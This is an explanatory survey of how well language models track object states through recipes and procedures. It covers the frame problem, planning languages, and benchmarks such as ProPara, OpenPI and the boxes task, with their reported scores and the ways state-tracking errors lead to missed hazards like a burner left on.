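# How well language models track the state of objects through multi-step procedures, and how tracking errors lead to missed hazards

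## What it means to track the state of a procedure

State tracking means working out what is true at a given point in a procedure from the starting conditions and every step taken since. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing. A cook who leaves the kitchen to answer the door comes back knowing that the oven is on and the dough is still in the bowl. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face the same task when they answer a question about a recipe, write a set of instructions or direct a household robot. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) divides the ability into three components: an internal model of the world in question, an understanding of how actions change it, and a memory of its current state.

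### Entities, attributes and states

A procedure's entities are the objects, substances and places whose condition it can change. In a kitchen, these include the pot, the water, the burner and the freezer. Each entity has attributes, which are features that can take different values, such as its location, its temperature, how full it is or whether it is on. The state is the full set of facts about all the entities at one moment.

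Whoever sets the task chooses how many attributes to record, and the choices differ widely. In *Reasoning about Actions and State Changes by Injecting Commonsense Knowledge*, Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2018) worked with 488 paragraphs about scientific processes and tracked two attributes, whether a thing exists and where it is. *PIGLeT* (2021) uses a simulated house called AI2-THOR that describes every object by 42 attributes, including temperature, which can be hot, cold or room temperature. A test that records only locations can't show whether a model knows that a burner is on, so a model could score perfectly and still fail to track whether any appliance in the house is on.

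### The update rule

A step in a procedure has preconditions, the facts that must be true before anyone can carry it out, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. For example, before a cook can take peas out of a freezer, the peas must be in the freezer and the freezer must be open. Afterward, the peas are in the cook's hand and no longer in the freezer.

This way of describing actions goes back to Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, a problem-solving program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. They gave each action a list of preconditions, a "delete list" of facts that it makes false and an "add list" of facts that it makes true. In the notation of Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench*, a test of reasoning about actions, the state *t* that results from performing action *a* in state *s* is

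*t* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

The backslash means "without" and ∪ means "together with". The new state is the old state minus the facts that the step deletes, plus the facts that it adds, with everything else unchanged. The rule applies only if all of the step's preconditions are already in *s*.

Suppose a cook wants to serve hot peas and follows seven steps. The table gives the state after each step, with changes in italics. Temperature has only two values, so lukewarm water counts as "not hot".

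| Step | Pot: place | Pot: fill | Pot: temperature | Burner | Freezer | Peas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | counter | empty | not hot | off | closed | in freezer |
| 1. Fill the pot with water | counter | *full* | not hot | off | closed | in freezer |
| 2. Put the pot on the burner | *burner* | full | not hot | off | closed | in freezer |
| 3. Switch the burner on | burner | full | not hot | *on* | closed | in freezer |
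| 4. Open the freezer | burner | full | not hot | on | *open* | in freezer |
| 5. Take out the peas | burner | full | not hot | on | open | *in hand* |
| 6. Put the peas in the pot | burner | full | not hot | on | open | *in pot* |
| (some minutes pass) | burner | full | *hot* | on | open | in pot |
| 7. Carry the pot to the table | *table* | full | hot | on | open | in pot |

Step 7 deletes the fact that the pot is on the burner and adds the fact that it is on the table. The rest of the last row is unchanged from the row above. So at the end the pot is full and hot, the burner is on with nothing on it, and the freezer is open. Step 7 mentions only the pot, so to know that the burner is on, a reader has to go back to step 3 and check that no later step switched it off. The cook was able to carry out every step because its preconditions held, and the peas are on the table as intended. But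 the kitchen is left in a hazard condition, a combination of facts that makes the state dangerous.

The peas are now on the table too, because they were in the pot, although step 7 does not mention them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes a similar case, in which a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and a spoon in the cup moves with it. Nilsson and Fikes dealt with some of these indirect changes, or side effects, by separating basic facts from derived ones. If the program had derived "box 1 is next to box 2" from the positions of the two boxes, it stored the derived fact with those positions and dropped it as soon as either box moved.

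### Why unchanged facts must be carried forward

Early researchers in artificial intelligence found the instruction to leave everything else alone surprisingly hard to express, obvious as it seems. In formal logic, a statement that carrying a pot changes its place does not imply that the burner stays on, so someone has to add that separately. The seven numbered steps and six attributes in the table make 42 combinations, and a value changes in only seven of them. The other 35 each need a statement such as "opening the freezer does not empty the pot". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in general, a world with M actions and N properties needs almost M times N of these statements. The frame problem is the difficulty of avoiding them. Nilsson and Fikes objected that an earlier system had to prove repeatedly that objects stay put when a robot moves about. They instead used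 the convention built into the update rule, which names what changes and assumes that the rest persists. That assumption has exceptions, since moving an object into a pot of paint does change its colour, and much of the later work went into handling such cases. For logic-based programs, the technical problem is now more or less solved.

A program that stores facts in a list needs almost no work to preserve them, because each entry stays until something overwrites it. A reader of a recipe has to keep track of the state themselves, because a recipe is a list of changes and the sentence describing the current step leaves out most of the state at that point.

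### Why "hot" differs from "on"

The pot's entry in the table changed to hot without a numbered step. The update rule handles the burner, which is on because the cook switched it on. But the pot got hot by standing on the lit burner for some minutes, and no action in the list has "pot is hot" among its effects.

Researchers in automated planning had to face this when they designed languages for describing problems to planning programs. Fox and Long (2011), in *PDDL2.1*, give a formal description of heating a pan of water. The pan must be full and on a heat source at the start and must remain so throughout, and its temperature rises with the time elapsed:

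temperature after *t* minutes = starting temperature + heating rate × *t*

Ignoring heat loss, water that starts at 20 °C and gains 10 degrees a minute reaches boiling point after eight minutes. The cook has to be beside the pan at the beginning and the end, but can be anywhere in between.

Boddy (2011), in *Imperfect Match*, objected to treating heating as one self-contained action. In Boddy's view, lighting a burner starts a process that may continue by itself until someone decides to intervene. Fox and Long (2011), in *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning*, adopted that structure in PDDL+, an extended planning language. In PDDL+, an action or an outside event starts a process, the process changes some quantity continuously, and another action or event stops it. A plan lists only the actions and their times, so a plan for cooking the peas would not list the process that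 heats the water. A plan may also achieve its goal while a process is still running. In the peas example, carrying the pot away stops the pot from being heated but leaves the burner on.

Heat also fades without any step that removes it, so the update rule alone would wrongly keep the pot on the table hot indefinitely. A burner, by contrast, stays on until somebody turns it off or the supply fails. Some simulators therefore compute temperature separately. *iGibson 2.0* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2021) describes a household simulator in which being on or off is a simple switch, while the temperature of food moves at each moment towards that of any active heat source close enough to affect it. A fish near a lit stove counts as cooked when its temperature passes one threshold and as burnt when it passes a higher one. After the stove goes off, the fish returns to room temperature but still looks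 burnt, because the simulator also stores the highest temperature the fish has reached. Tracking the fish therefore takes three rules: its location stays the same until something moves it, its temperature falls once the heat is off, and its burnt state is permanent.

### What a language model has to work with

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. It handles text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. Given some input, the model predicts the next token, adds it to the input, and repeats until the answer is complete. Its designers do not build in a table for tracking objects such as pots and burners. If the model has an equivalent, it learned it in training, and only experiments can show whether it did.

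A model can also write intermediate text before it answers, such as notes after every step on where the pot is and whether the burner is on. Researchers usually call this written reasoning chain of thought. The notes help because they become part of the input from which the model predicts later tokens, so they serve as a memory. Rezaee and colleagues point out that the transformer, the standard design of language model, has no other memory that it can write to while it produces an answer.

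In one simple test, three people stand in a line, pairs of them swap places up to ten times, and the model must say whether one person is now to the left or the right of another. Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, was right 52% of the time after ten swaps when it answered directly, about what guessing would give. With written reasoning, it reached 84%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from the same year, got every case right after ten swaps without writing anything down. Each figure is based on 50 test cases. Neither model is among the leading ones in 2026, and tracking three people in a line is a very simple task, but the comparison shows that a state-tracking score means little unless one knows which model produced it and whether the model could write notes first.

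### Reading, planning and acting

The same update rule serves three rather different jobs, and experiments on language models usually test only one of them.

In a reading task, the model answers questions about a procedure that someone else has written. Tandon and colleagues define the task as predicting the value of every property after every sentence, given a paragraph, a set of entities and a set of properties. In their example, a short account of hydroelectric power, the water flows downwards and then spins the turbines. After the second sentence, the water should be recorded as being at the turbine, which the text implies but does not quite state. An older neural network, trained specially for such paragraphs, predicted that the water had moved from "water" to "gravity". These early systems processed a text one sentence at a time and could not revise earlier predictions, so mistakes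 compounded as the process grew longer. Reading still gives a model one great advantage, because the text supplies the correct steps in order and the model has to infer only their consequences.

A planner also has to choose the steps. Kokel and colleagues use "plan" to mean a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, where each action is possible in the state left by the previous ones. The planner must therefore predict each intermediate state before anything has happened. Nilsson and Fikes distinguished applying an action to a model of the world, which is planning, from running the routine that makes a robot move. A mistake in planning doesn't physically stop the planner, so one that wrongly assumes the freezer is already open can keep writing sensible-looking steps. The seven steps for the peas fully meet the definition of a plan if the goal is hot peas on the table, because that goal includes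 nothing about the burner.

An agent that acts with feedback gets some information after each step, such as a camera image or a message that an action has failed. With feedback, the robot discovers that the freezer is closed as soon as it reaches for the peas. This makes some tracking unnecessary, but not all of it. A robot at the table with its camera on the pot cannot see the burner behind it, so it must either remember the burner's state or go back and look. Looking does not always reveal an object's current state, either. In Li and colleagues' simulator, an agent cannot read an object's temperature and has to infer it from appearance. Burnt food still looks burnt after it cools, so the robot can see that the fish was once hot enough to burn, but not whether it is still hot.

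## States that recipes and instructions imply but do not say

Any cook told to add blueberries to a muffin mix and bake it for half an hour knows, without being told, that the blueberries will then be in the oven and getting hotter. *Simulating Action Dynamics with Neural Process Networks* (Bosselut, Levy and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to explain why software that only looks up stated facts does badly on instructions. *A Dataset for Tracking Entities in Open Domain Procedural Text* (Tandon, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1981 estimate that only about 12% of what people understand from a text is explicit in it.

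To test whether a program can infer the states a text leaves out, someone has to record the true state after every step. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers did this for science paragraphs, recipes and household how-to articles. The resulting tests differ mainly in which changes they include. ProPara covers two attributes, Recipes covers six, and OpenPI's annotators could name any change they thought of.

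### ProPara's grid of entities and steps

Dalvi Mishra, Huang and colleagues built ProPara, the set of 488 science paragraphs mentioned in the previous section, at the Allen Institute for AI and described it in *Tracking State Changes in Procedural Text* (2018). Crowd workers wrote the paragraphs in answer to prompts such as "What happens during photosynthesis?" Expert annotators then listed the entities that change in each paragraph and marked where each one begins or ceases to exist. Other crowd workers filled in every entity's location after every sentence, using either words from the paragraph or "unknown". This gave 81,345 labels, arranged as one grid per paragraph.

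Here is the grid for a simplified paragraph on photosynthesis. A dash means that the entity does not exist at that point.

| Sentence | Water | Light | CO2 | Mixture | Sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the process) | soil | sun | unknown | – | – |
| 1. Roots absorb water from soil | roots | sun | unknown | – | – |
| 2. The water flows to the leaf | leaf | sun | unknown | – | – |
| 3. Light from the sun and CO2 enter the leaf | leaf | leaf | leaf | – | – |
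| 4. The light, water and CO2 combine into a mixture | – | – | – | leaf | – |
| 5. Mixture forms sugar | – | – | – | – | leaf |

The sugar ends up in the leaf, although no sentence places it there. The reader has to infer that because the water, light and CO2 were all in the leaf when they combined, the mixture and whatever forms from it must be there too. The reader also has to understand that "combine" means the three ingredients no longer exist separately. Some of the reasoning runs backwards, since light first appears in sentence 3, which implies that it was at the sun during the earlier steps.

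The score for a program's grid depends on three kinds of question about each entity: whether the process creates, destroys or moves it, in which sentence, and where. None of the processes in the test paragraphs appear in the training data. To estimate how well people do, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues used the annotator who agreed best with the others on each paragraph. These annotators averaged 81% across the three kinds of question but only 63% on "where", because even careful readers often choose different words for a place. The best program they tested, their own ProGlobal, averaged 45%. Two older programs, which had done well on computer-generated stories about objects moving around a house, scored about 26%.

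Researchers examined 100 of ProGlobal's errors. In 37 of them, the paragraph only implied that something had begun or ceased to exist. For example, one paragraph describes fuel going into a generator, which then converts mechanical energy into electrical energy, and the reader has to infer that the fuel gets used up. Another 27 errors came from wrong or badly delimited locations, and in nine the program wrongly kept an old location or carried forward an earlier mistake.

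### Common-sense constraints in early systems

The photosynthesis paragraph also shows how these early programs went wrong. ProLocal, a simpler program by the same team, judged each sentence separately, then filled the gaps by assuming that things stay where they are unless something moves them. Nilsson and Fikes had built the same rule into their robot planner. ProLocal correctly placed the light at the sun from the beginning. But the rule works only if the program recognises what has changed. ProLocal did not recognise that combining destroys the ingredients, so it kept the water, light and CO2 in the leaf after they had turned into sugar. ProGlobal, which read the whole paragraph at once, put the sugar in the right place but had the light and CO2 appear in the leaf without coming from anywhere.

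Tandon and colleagues, whose 2018 work also supplied the hydroelectric example, tried to prevent such mistakes by giving their program, ProStruct, some general knowledge. ProStruct chose the sequence of changes for the whole paragraph together. At each sentence, every entity could move, be created, be destroyed or stay the same. Five entities give 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations for one sentence, so the program also needed a way to discard most of them.

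Some of the constraints were absolute. An entity has to exist before it can move or be destroyed, nothing that already exists can be created, and no entity can change before the paragraph has mentioned it. Three further limits came from patterns in the training data, such as how many of the entities usually change in a single sentence. Other constraints only made a prediction less likely. For these, the researchers collected web sentences on the paragraph's topic and counted how often they described, say, a generator as moving. They turned the count into a probability and combined it with the program's own judgement:

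score of a change = λ × (program's score) + (1 − λ) × log P(change, given the entity and topic)

The program learned the weight λ during training.

This knowledge removed several errors. Without the web counts, the program predicted that a generator changed location in a paragraph about nuclear power. With them, it no longer predicted the move, and it also predicted that a combustion engine creates a spark, which it had previously missed. In another paragraph, the program had predicted that electricity was created in the second sentence, although the electricity had already entered a supply unit in the first. The absolute constraints ruled out that prediction.

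The constraints made the program more cautious. Precision, the share of predicted changes that were right, rose from 47% for ProGlobal to 74% for ProStruct, while recall, the share of real changes that were found, fell from 52% to 42%. ProStruct still had the higher F1, a standard average of precision and recall, at 53.7 to ProGlobal's 49.4. The web counts could also cause errors, as when the program rejected the correct prediction that sediment breaks down, because the web sentences called the material "deposits".

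One of the absolute constraints, which forbids changes to unmentioned entities, excludes some correct answers. In a paragraph on combustion engines, a spark ignites fuel in one sentence, and pressure pushes a piston in the next. The ignition creates the pressure, but the first sentence doesn't mention pressure, so a program with this constraint cannot record the pressure's creation at the right step. The same constraint would prevent it from tracking a knife that a recipe assumes but never names.

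Later systems added knowledge in other ways. *The Role of Semantic Parsing in Understanding Procedural Text* (2023) lists one that drew on ConceptNet, a public database of everyday concepts, and another built on a large generative language model. In *Procedural Text Understanding via Scene-Wise Evolution* (2022), Tang, Lin and colleagues tracked all the entities together, reasoning that if water and minerals combine, they must be in the same place.

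### Recipes and the effects of verbs

Temperature, which ProPara leaves out, is one of six ingredient attributes in the Recipes data of Bosselut and colleagues. The others are location, cookedness, composition (whether the ingredient has been combined with others), shape and cleanliness. Temperature can be hot, cold or room temperature, and cookedness can be cooked or raw. Location has more than 260 values, including the pan, the cupboard and the garbage.

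To label the training recipes, the researchers collected 384 cooking verbs, and seven crowd workers marked which attributes each one changes. Braising leaves an ingredient cooked and hot, slicing leaves it separated, and refrigerating leaves it cold and in the refrigerator. A simple matching procedure then applied these effects to 65,816 training recipes. People labelled the changes sentence by sentence in another 875 recipes, 700 of which were for the final test.

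The program that learned from this data, a neural process network, stores a list of numbers (a vector) for each ingredient and treats each verb as an operation on those vectors. For each sentence it chooses the verbs and the ingredients that they affect, averages the chosen ingredients' vectors, and applies the verbs to get a proposed new vector. It then updates every ingredient:

new vector = *a* × (proposed vector) + (1 − *a*) × (old vector)

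Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the program selected that ingredient. In "mix the flour and water", *a* should be close to 1 for both, so the same new vector overwrites their old ones. For the sugar still in its bag, *a* should be close to 0, so its vector barely changes. This formula is a learned, approximate version of the update rule in the previous section, and its second term carries the unchanged facts forward.

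The program found 75% of the affected ingredients when they were still separate, but only 20% when they were part of a mixture. When the step was to top a pizza with jalapeños, for example, it selected only the jalapeños and missed the pizza's crust, sauce, cheeses, onion and chicken. It predicted the resulting states with 55% accuracy, averaged over the six attributes and scaled down for selecting the wrong ingredients.

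Only ingredients have states in this data. One recipe starts by preheating the oven to 425 degrees, but the oven is not an entity, so that change cannot be recorded.

### OpenPI, where annotators named the changes

OpenPI removed the fixed lists. Its 810 articles come from WikiHow, a website of everyday instructions, and cover cooking, gardening, crafts, sport, cars and health. For each step, crowd workers listed up to six changes by filling in a template with an entity, one of its attributes, and the attribute's value before and after the step. One article explains how to use a potato to keep car windows from fogging, and its first step is to cut the potato in half. The annotators recorded that the potato went from whole to half and the knife from clean to dirty and from dry to moist. After other workers voted to remove doubtful entries, 29,928 changes remained.

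About 40% of the entities that OpenPI's annotators named did not appear in the text, including the knife and cutting board in several recipes. Roughly a third of these were other names for, or parts of, something the text did mention. The other two thirds, about a quarter of all the entities, were things the writer had taken for granted, such as containers, work surfaces and cooking tools. In the health articles, 55% of the entities were unmentioned. All the attributes in the ProPara and Recipes datasets, with their synonyms, accounted for only about 40% of those the annotators used.

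Human annotators also leave out state changes. In OpenPI, annotators who saw a picture of each step wrote 4.3 changes per step, compared with 3.8 for those who had only the text. A judge who checked the finished data for omissions added another 8.5%. About 40% of these additions were indirect effects, such as a food container getting colder in the freezer along with the food. Roughly 35% were overlooked attributes, such as whether something was open or closed. The ground truth in OpenPI is therefore what several people thought worth mentioning, and it is least reliable for the kind of background fact that matters for a hazard.

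Free wording also makes scoring difficult. The scoring method matches each predicted change with the most similar annotated one, then measures how far the words for the before and after states overlap. After further training on OpenPI, GPT-2, a 2019 language model, reached an F1 of 16.1 using BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences, and 4.3 when the wording had to match exactly. Tandon and colleagues (2020) also scored about 200 cases by hand and got results around ten points higher. The entity was wrong in 59% of the faulty predictions, and in 29% of those cases the correct entity was not in the text. *OpenPI-C* (2023) cleaned up errors in the annotations and found that the scoring favoured repetition.

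### What language models have scored since 2023

There appear to be no scores for the leading models of 2025 or 2026 on ProPara, Recipes, OpenPI or its revision, OpenPI2.0. *Chain-of-Procedure* (2026) counts ProPara and OpenPI among the early text-based tests and describes a shift towards images and video. *An Agentic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Programming* (2026) still uses ProPara, but to demonstrate how a program can enforce rules, such as the rule that an object labelled "destroy" must cease to exist.

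*Order-Based Pre-training Strategies for Procedural Text Understanding* (Nandy, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports the latest ProPara scores for general-purpose language models. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 with three worked examples in the prompt and no further training. They also built small models, about a fourteenth the size of that Llama, and trained them first on shuffled recipes and then on ProPara. The table shows the best of these small models overall. All figures are percentages.

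| System | Whether it changes | When | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGlobal (2018) | 63.0 | 36.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, three examples | 51.3 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5, three examples | 62.4 | 34.7 | 15.8 |
| Small model trained for the task (2024) | 73.7 | 43.2 | 32.7 |
| Human annotators | 91.7 | 87.7 | 63.0 |

GPT-3.5 scored about the same as ProGlobal on whether and when an entity changes, but less than half as high on where the change happens. The original scoring may explain part of that gap, because it accepts only the annotated phrase or a part of it, so a model that answers in longer phrases loses marks. On the Recipes dataset, Nandy and colleagues report 65.3% accuracy for their best small model and 51.3% for the neural process network. They did not test GPT-3.5 or Llama on that dataset.

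Large models seem to do even worse on OpenPI. In *Understand the Dynamic World*, Li and Huang (2023) prompted GPT-4 and got an exact-match F1 of at most 1.25, compared with 7.84 for their own system, which was trained on OpenPI and looked up related concepts in ConceptNet. Some of GPT-4's errors were real failures to infer a change. It predicted that nothing would change at the step "gather the supplies you will need", and it predicted a smell of flowers at a step that suggested baking bread for the smell. But the large models also lost marks for not following the answer template, and Li and Huang's system had trained on more than 20,000 examples of the annotators' phrasing.

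A hand check suggests that exact wording accounts for much of the difference. *OPENPI2.0* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) grouped different names for the same thing, such as "coffee maker" and "espresso machine", and asked models which attributes of which entities change at each step. Even with the grouping and added paraphrases, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model related to GPT-3.5, had an F1 of only 0.155. Yet when the researchers read its answers for 20 procedures, they judged 82% of the proposed changes correct. The more serious fault was that the model left out 383 changes, while getting 585 right. Gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, was weaker: 59% of its proposals were correct, and a third named attributes that did not change.

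Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which overlooking a change leads to a wrong conclusion. On a dark, freezing and windy night, a woman lights a torch, hangs it by the window and then opens the window. GPT-3.5-turbo answered that she could now see better because of the natural light. When the researchers first had it describe what happens to the window, the wind and the flames, its answer mentioned that the draught might disturb the torch, and it lowered its estimate. The benefit was small across a whole set of questions about how steps affect the likelihood of events. Listing the changes to the most important entities raised the model's score from 0.348 to 0.402 on the development questions, but only from 0.362 to 0.370 on the test questions.

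Models appear to do better on the most recent recipe test. *A Highly Clean Recipe Dataset with Ingredient States Annotation for State Probing* (Toyooka, Aizawa and Yamakata, 2025) uses 100 recipes from Japanese television cooking programmes. For each step, two annotators recorded only which food items it used up and which it produced. Applying those changes to the previous list of items gave the full list after the step, the same kind of update rule that Nilsson and Fikes used. The tests used 40 of the recipes, and the models had to answer without written reasoning.

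GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right 81% of the time when asked whether an ingredient was still untouched after a given step, where guessing gives 50%. When asked which of the items present at that point contained a given ingredient, it was right 88% of the time, where guessing gives at most about 19%. The second question resembles the one on which the neural process network found only 20% of combined ingredients, but it is easier because the model is given the correct list of items to choose from. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a Chinese model that was also given a photograph of the finished dish, scored 94% and 89% on the two questions after training on the other 60 recipes.

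Its remaining mistakes involved ingredients that were thrown away or divided. In one recipe, the cook discards the oil from a pan and makes a sauce in the same pan, and the model answered that the sauce contained the oil. In another, the cook sets aside some marinade for dipping and soaks the fish in the rest. The model answered that the leftover marinade contained soy sauce but the fried fish did not.

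### Results by attribute

These tests give separate results for only a few attributes. ProPara separates existence from location, and location is harder for every system in the table, as it is for people. OpenPI also suggests that location is hard. Most of its phrases that relate one entity to another describe places, and GPT-2 got 184 of its 210 predictions of such phrases wrong. In OpenPI2.0, location makes up 204 of the 1,145 attribute labels in the development data, but Zhang and colleagues do not report accuracy for individual attributes.

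Temperature and amount are labeled but not scored separately. Bosselut and colleagues average the score for temperature with those for the other five attributes. "Hot", "cold", "full" and "empty" are among the 12 adjectives that OpenPI's annotators used most, but the published results do not show how often models get them right. There is even less evidence on whether models track appliances being on or off and doors being open or closed. ProPara and Recipes have no attribute for these states, and OpenPI's 12 most common adjectives do not include "on", "off", "open" or "closed".

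## Telling tracking apart from copying and guessing

A model can answer a question about a recipe correctly without tracking anything. If the butter starts in the fridge and no step moves it, the model can copy the location from the start of the text. If asked where the beaten eggs are, it can safely guess "in a bowl" from other recipes without reading this one. Real recipes and science paragraphs contain many such cases, so a good score on them is weak evidence of tracking. Since 2021, researchers have tried to design tests on which copying and guessing both fail.

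### Reading states from inside a model

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for object states inside two small language models, BART and T5. These models turn each token they process into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read facts from the activations. They kept the probe simple so that it could pick up a state the model had already worked out but could not work one out itself.

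One of the two sets of texts, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid, then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The probe predicted each beaker's current contents from only the activations for the words that describe that beaker at the start of the text. It was right for 75.0% of beakers with BART and 75.5% with T5. A rule that ignores the instructions and repeats the starting contents would be right for 62.7%. The probe got all seven beakers right in only 7.6% of cases with BART and 14.3% with T5.

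Li and colleagues also edited T5's activations. In a text where someone drains one beaker, they replaced the activations for a second beaker with those from a text where someone drains the second beaker. After the edit, 75% of the next instructions T5 wrote made sense with both beakers empty, up from 38%. They concluded that models trained only on text build a rough picture of the situation the text describes.

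Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, went back to the beaker results and found that few of the questions required tracking. In 62.7% of cases, the beaker still held what it had held at the start. In another 24.9%, a beaker that had contained liquid was now empty, and an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" gives that away by itself. Only the remaining 12.4% required combining the starting contents with later instructions. The probe was right in 86.8% of the easy cases and 3.1% of the hard ones, which accounts for the overall figure:

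0.876 × 86.8% + 0.124 × 3.1% ≈ 76%

The other set of texts came from TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games, and included attributes such as whether a door is open or locked. With T5, the probe was right about 96.9% of the objects and pairs of objects. But some facts never varied, such as the chest of drawers being in the bedroom. Kim and Schuster calculated that always giving the most common answer from the training data would score 88.5%. They also objected that the edited beaker in the editing experiment always ended up empty, so the result may show only that the activations encoded the word "drain".

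BART and T5 may still be able to track states. Kim and Schuster said it was unclear whether the problem lay in the models or the test, so they wrote a new test.

### The boxes task

They set four requirements. The correct state should not be one that is common in ordinary text, such as eggs being in a bowl. No single word, such as "drain", should give away the answer. Any examples the model sees beforehand should share little wording with the test questions. The model should not be able to succeed by reusing an answer it has seen with new names.

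A program generated 2,200 scenarios to meet these requirements. Each has seven boxes, numbered 0 to 6, and objects drawn from 100 everyday nouns such as "book", "rock" and "brain". No box holds more than three objects. Twelve random operations follow, each putting new objects into a box, removing objects from one, or moving objects between two. No operation empties a box outright, because a model could then ignore everything before it. The researchers asked for the contents of every box at the start and again after each operation, which makes 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario.

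In one example, five operations move the glass from Box 6 to Box 4, put a gift in Box 5, move the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6, put milk in Box 4, and remove the mirror and the sheet from Box 3.

| Box | At the start | After five operations | Operations on this box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | painting | painting | 0 |
| 1 | bell | bell | 0 |
| 2 | guitar | empty | 1 |
| 3 | egg, mirror, sheet | egg | 1 |
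| 4 | chemical | chemical, glass, milk | 2 |
| 5 | disk, wire | disk, wire, gift | 1 |
| 6 | glass, knife | knife, guitar | 2 |

The model must say what Box 6 contains. Copying the box's initial contents gives the glass and the knife, which is wrong because the glass was removed and the guitar was added. The model's answer counts as correct only if it names exactly the knife and the guitar, in either order. Copying works for Boxes 0 and 1, so Kim and Schuster reported accuracy separately for each number of operations on the box in question. Box 6 counts as a two-operation case, although the text describes five operations in total.

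They also compared the models with a fairly well-informed guess, which picks up to three objects at random from those the text mentions together with the box. For Box 6, these are the glass, the knife and the guitar. If the guess is equally likely to contain zero, one, two or three objects, it is exactly right one time in 12.

Rezaee and colleagues ran a similar check by comparing each model with a system that ignores every update. They point out that adding people to the line of three described earlier does not make every question harder, because more of the questions are then about two people who never moved.

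### Results by model

The models in the 2023 study answered without written reasoning, after seeing two worked examples. OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and two versions of Google's much smaller Flan-T5 mostly repeated the starting contents. The Flan-T5 models were almost never right about a box whose contents had changed. Only text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, consistently beat the random guess. After seven operations on a box, it still listed the contents perfectly in more than a quarter of cases. GPT-4 did considerably better, but its accuracy also fell as operations accumulated.

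Two further versions tested whether text-davinci-003 relied on familiar wording or on the names in each operation. Replacing "box" with "container" and changing the objects and verbs lowered its accuracy slightly, and only when more than two operations had affected a container. The model had more trouble when operations did not name the objects, such as moving "the contents of Box 2" to Box 6. Its accuracy then fell rapidly towards the level of random guessing as the operations added up. The peas that move to the table inside the pot pose the same problem, since the step that moves them names only the pot.

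T5, a small model, can also learn the task. After training on thousands of boxes examples, it was almost perfect on new scenarios of the same kind, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the test was worded differently from the training examples. When the wording differed and the training examples contained at most two operations each, T5 did no better than random guessing.

### Training on program code

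Kim and Schuster compared six GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, and the three that OpenAI had trained on large amounts of program code did best. They suggested that code teaches a model to follow changing values, because a programmer who writes "x = 3" and later "x = x + 1" has to know the current value of x. But OpenAI had published little about how it trained these models, so other differences between them could explain the result.

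*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested whether training on code improves entity tracking by comparing open models with versions trained further on code. Meta's Code Llama, for example, is Llama 2 with further training on 500 billion tokens of code. Code Llama was clearly better than Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the code version of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model was also clearly better than the original. The gains were small for the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama and for Google's CodeGemma. Extra training on mathematics made little difference. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama also trained to follow instructions, was right in 64.9% of cases where at least one operation had affected the box.

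The pairs are good evidence that the extra training helped, but weaker evidence that code was the reason. Kim and colleagues did not have a version of Llama 2 trained on the same amount of additional ordinary text to compare against. One of the mathematics datasets was also about a hundred times smaller than Code Llama's code data.

Their results also show that a single accuracy score can be misleading. The original 7-billion-parameter Llama was right 97.9% of the time about boxes that no operation had touched and 4.3% of the time about the rest. Its overall accuracy of 28.7% depends mainly on the share of untouched boxes in the test.

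### A shortcut that the boxes task missed

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reworded the task in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* to make copying harder. The original text begins with sentences such as "Box 1 contains the apple" and ends with "Box 1 contains", so a model can find the earlier match and copy what follows it. The new version begins with "The apple is in Box 1". The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers by the number of operations on the box, when models answered without written reasoning.

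| Operations on the box | Code Llama 13B, two examples | Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | Llama 3.1 70B, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 | 28.8 | 91.5 |
| 2 | 37.6 | 56.3 | 78.6 |
| 3 | 12.3 | 26.5 | 74.3 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 73.3 |
| 5 | 12.6 | 29.8 | 64.0 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 49.7 | 76.8 |
| 7 | 8.3 | 26.4 | 55.3 |

Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised Llama's accuracy after one operation from 28.8% to 91.5%, so the lower figure reflects the prompt more than Llama's tracking ability. One likely reason for the low score is that the prompt without examples ended with "contains the", which leaves no natural way to say that a box is empty. Even with the examples, Llama was wrong in almost half of cases after seven operations.

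The original task also allowed a shortcut. Each object exists only once, so a model can ignore a removed object, whichever box it came from, without being marked wrong for it. Tang and colleagues found signs of this shortcut inside the models and wrote new items to expose it. In one kind, Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and someone removes the pill from Box 0. Code Llama 13B then wrongly left the pill out of Box 3 in 56% of cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 27%. In another kind, someone removes an object and later puts it into a different box. Code Llama lost track of the object in 62% of cases, and Llama 3.1 in 1%. Switching off one of two lit burners has the same structure as removing one of the two pills, although these items involve only boxes.

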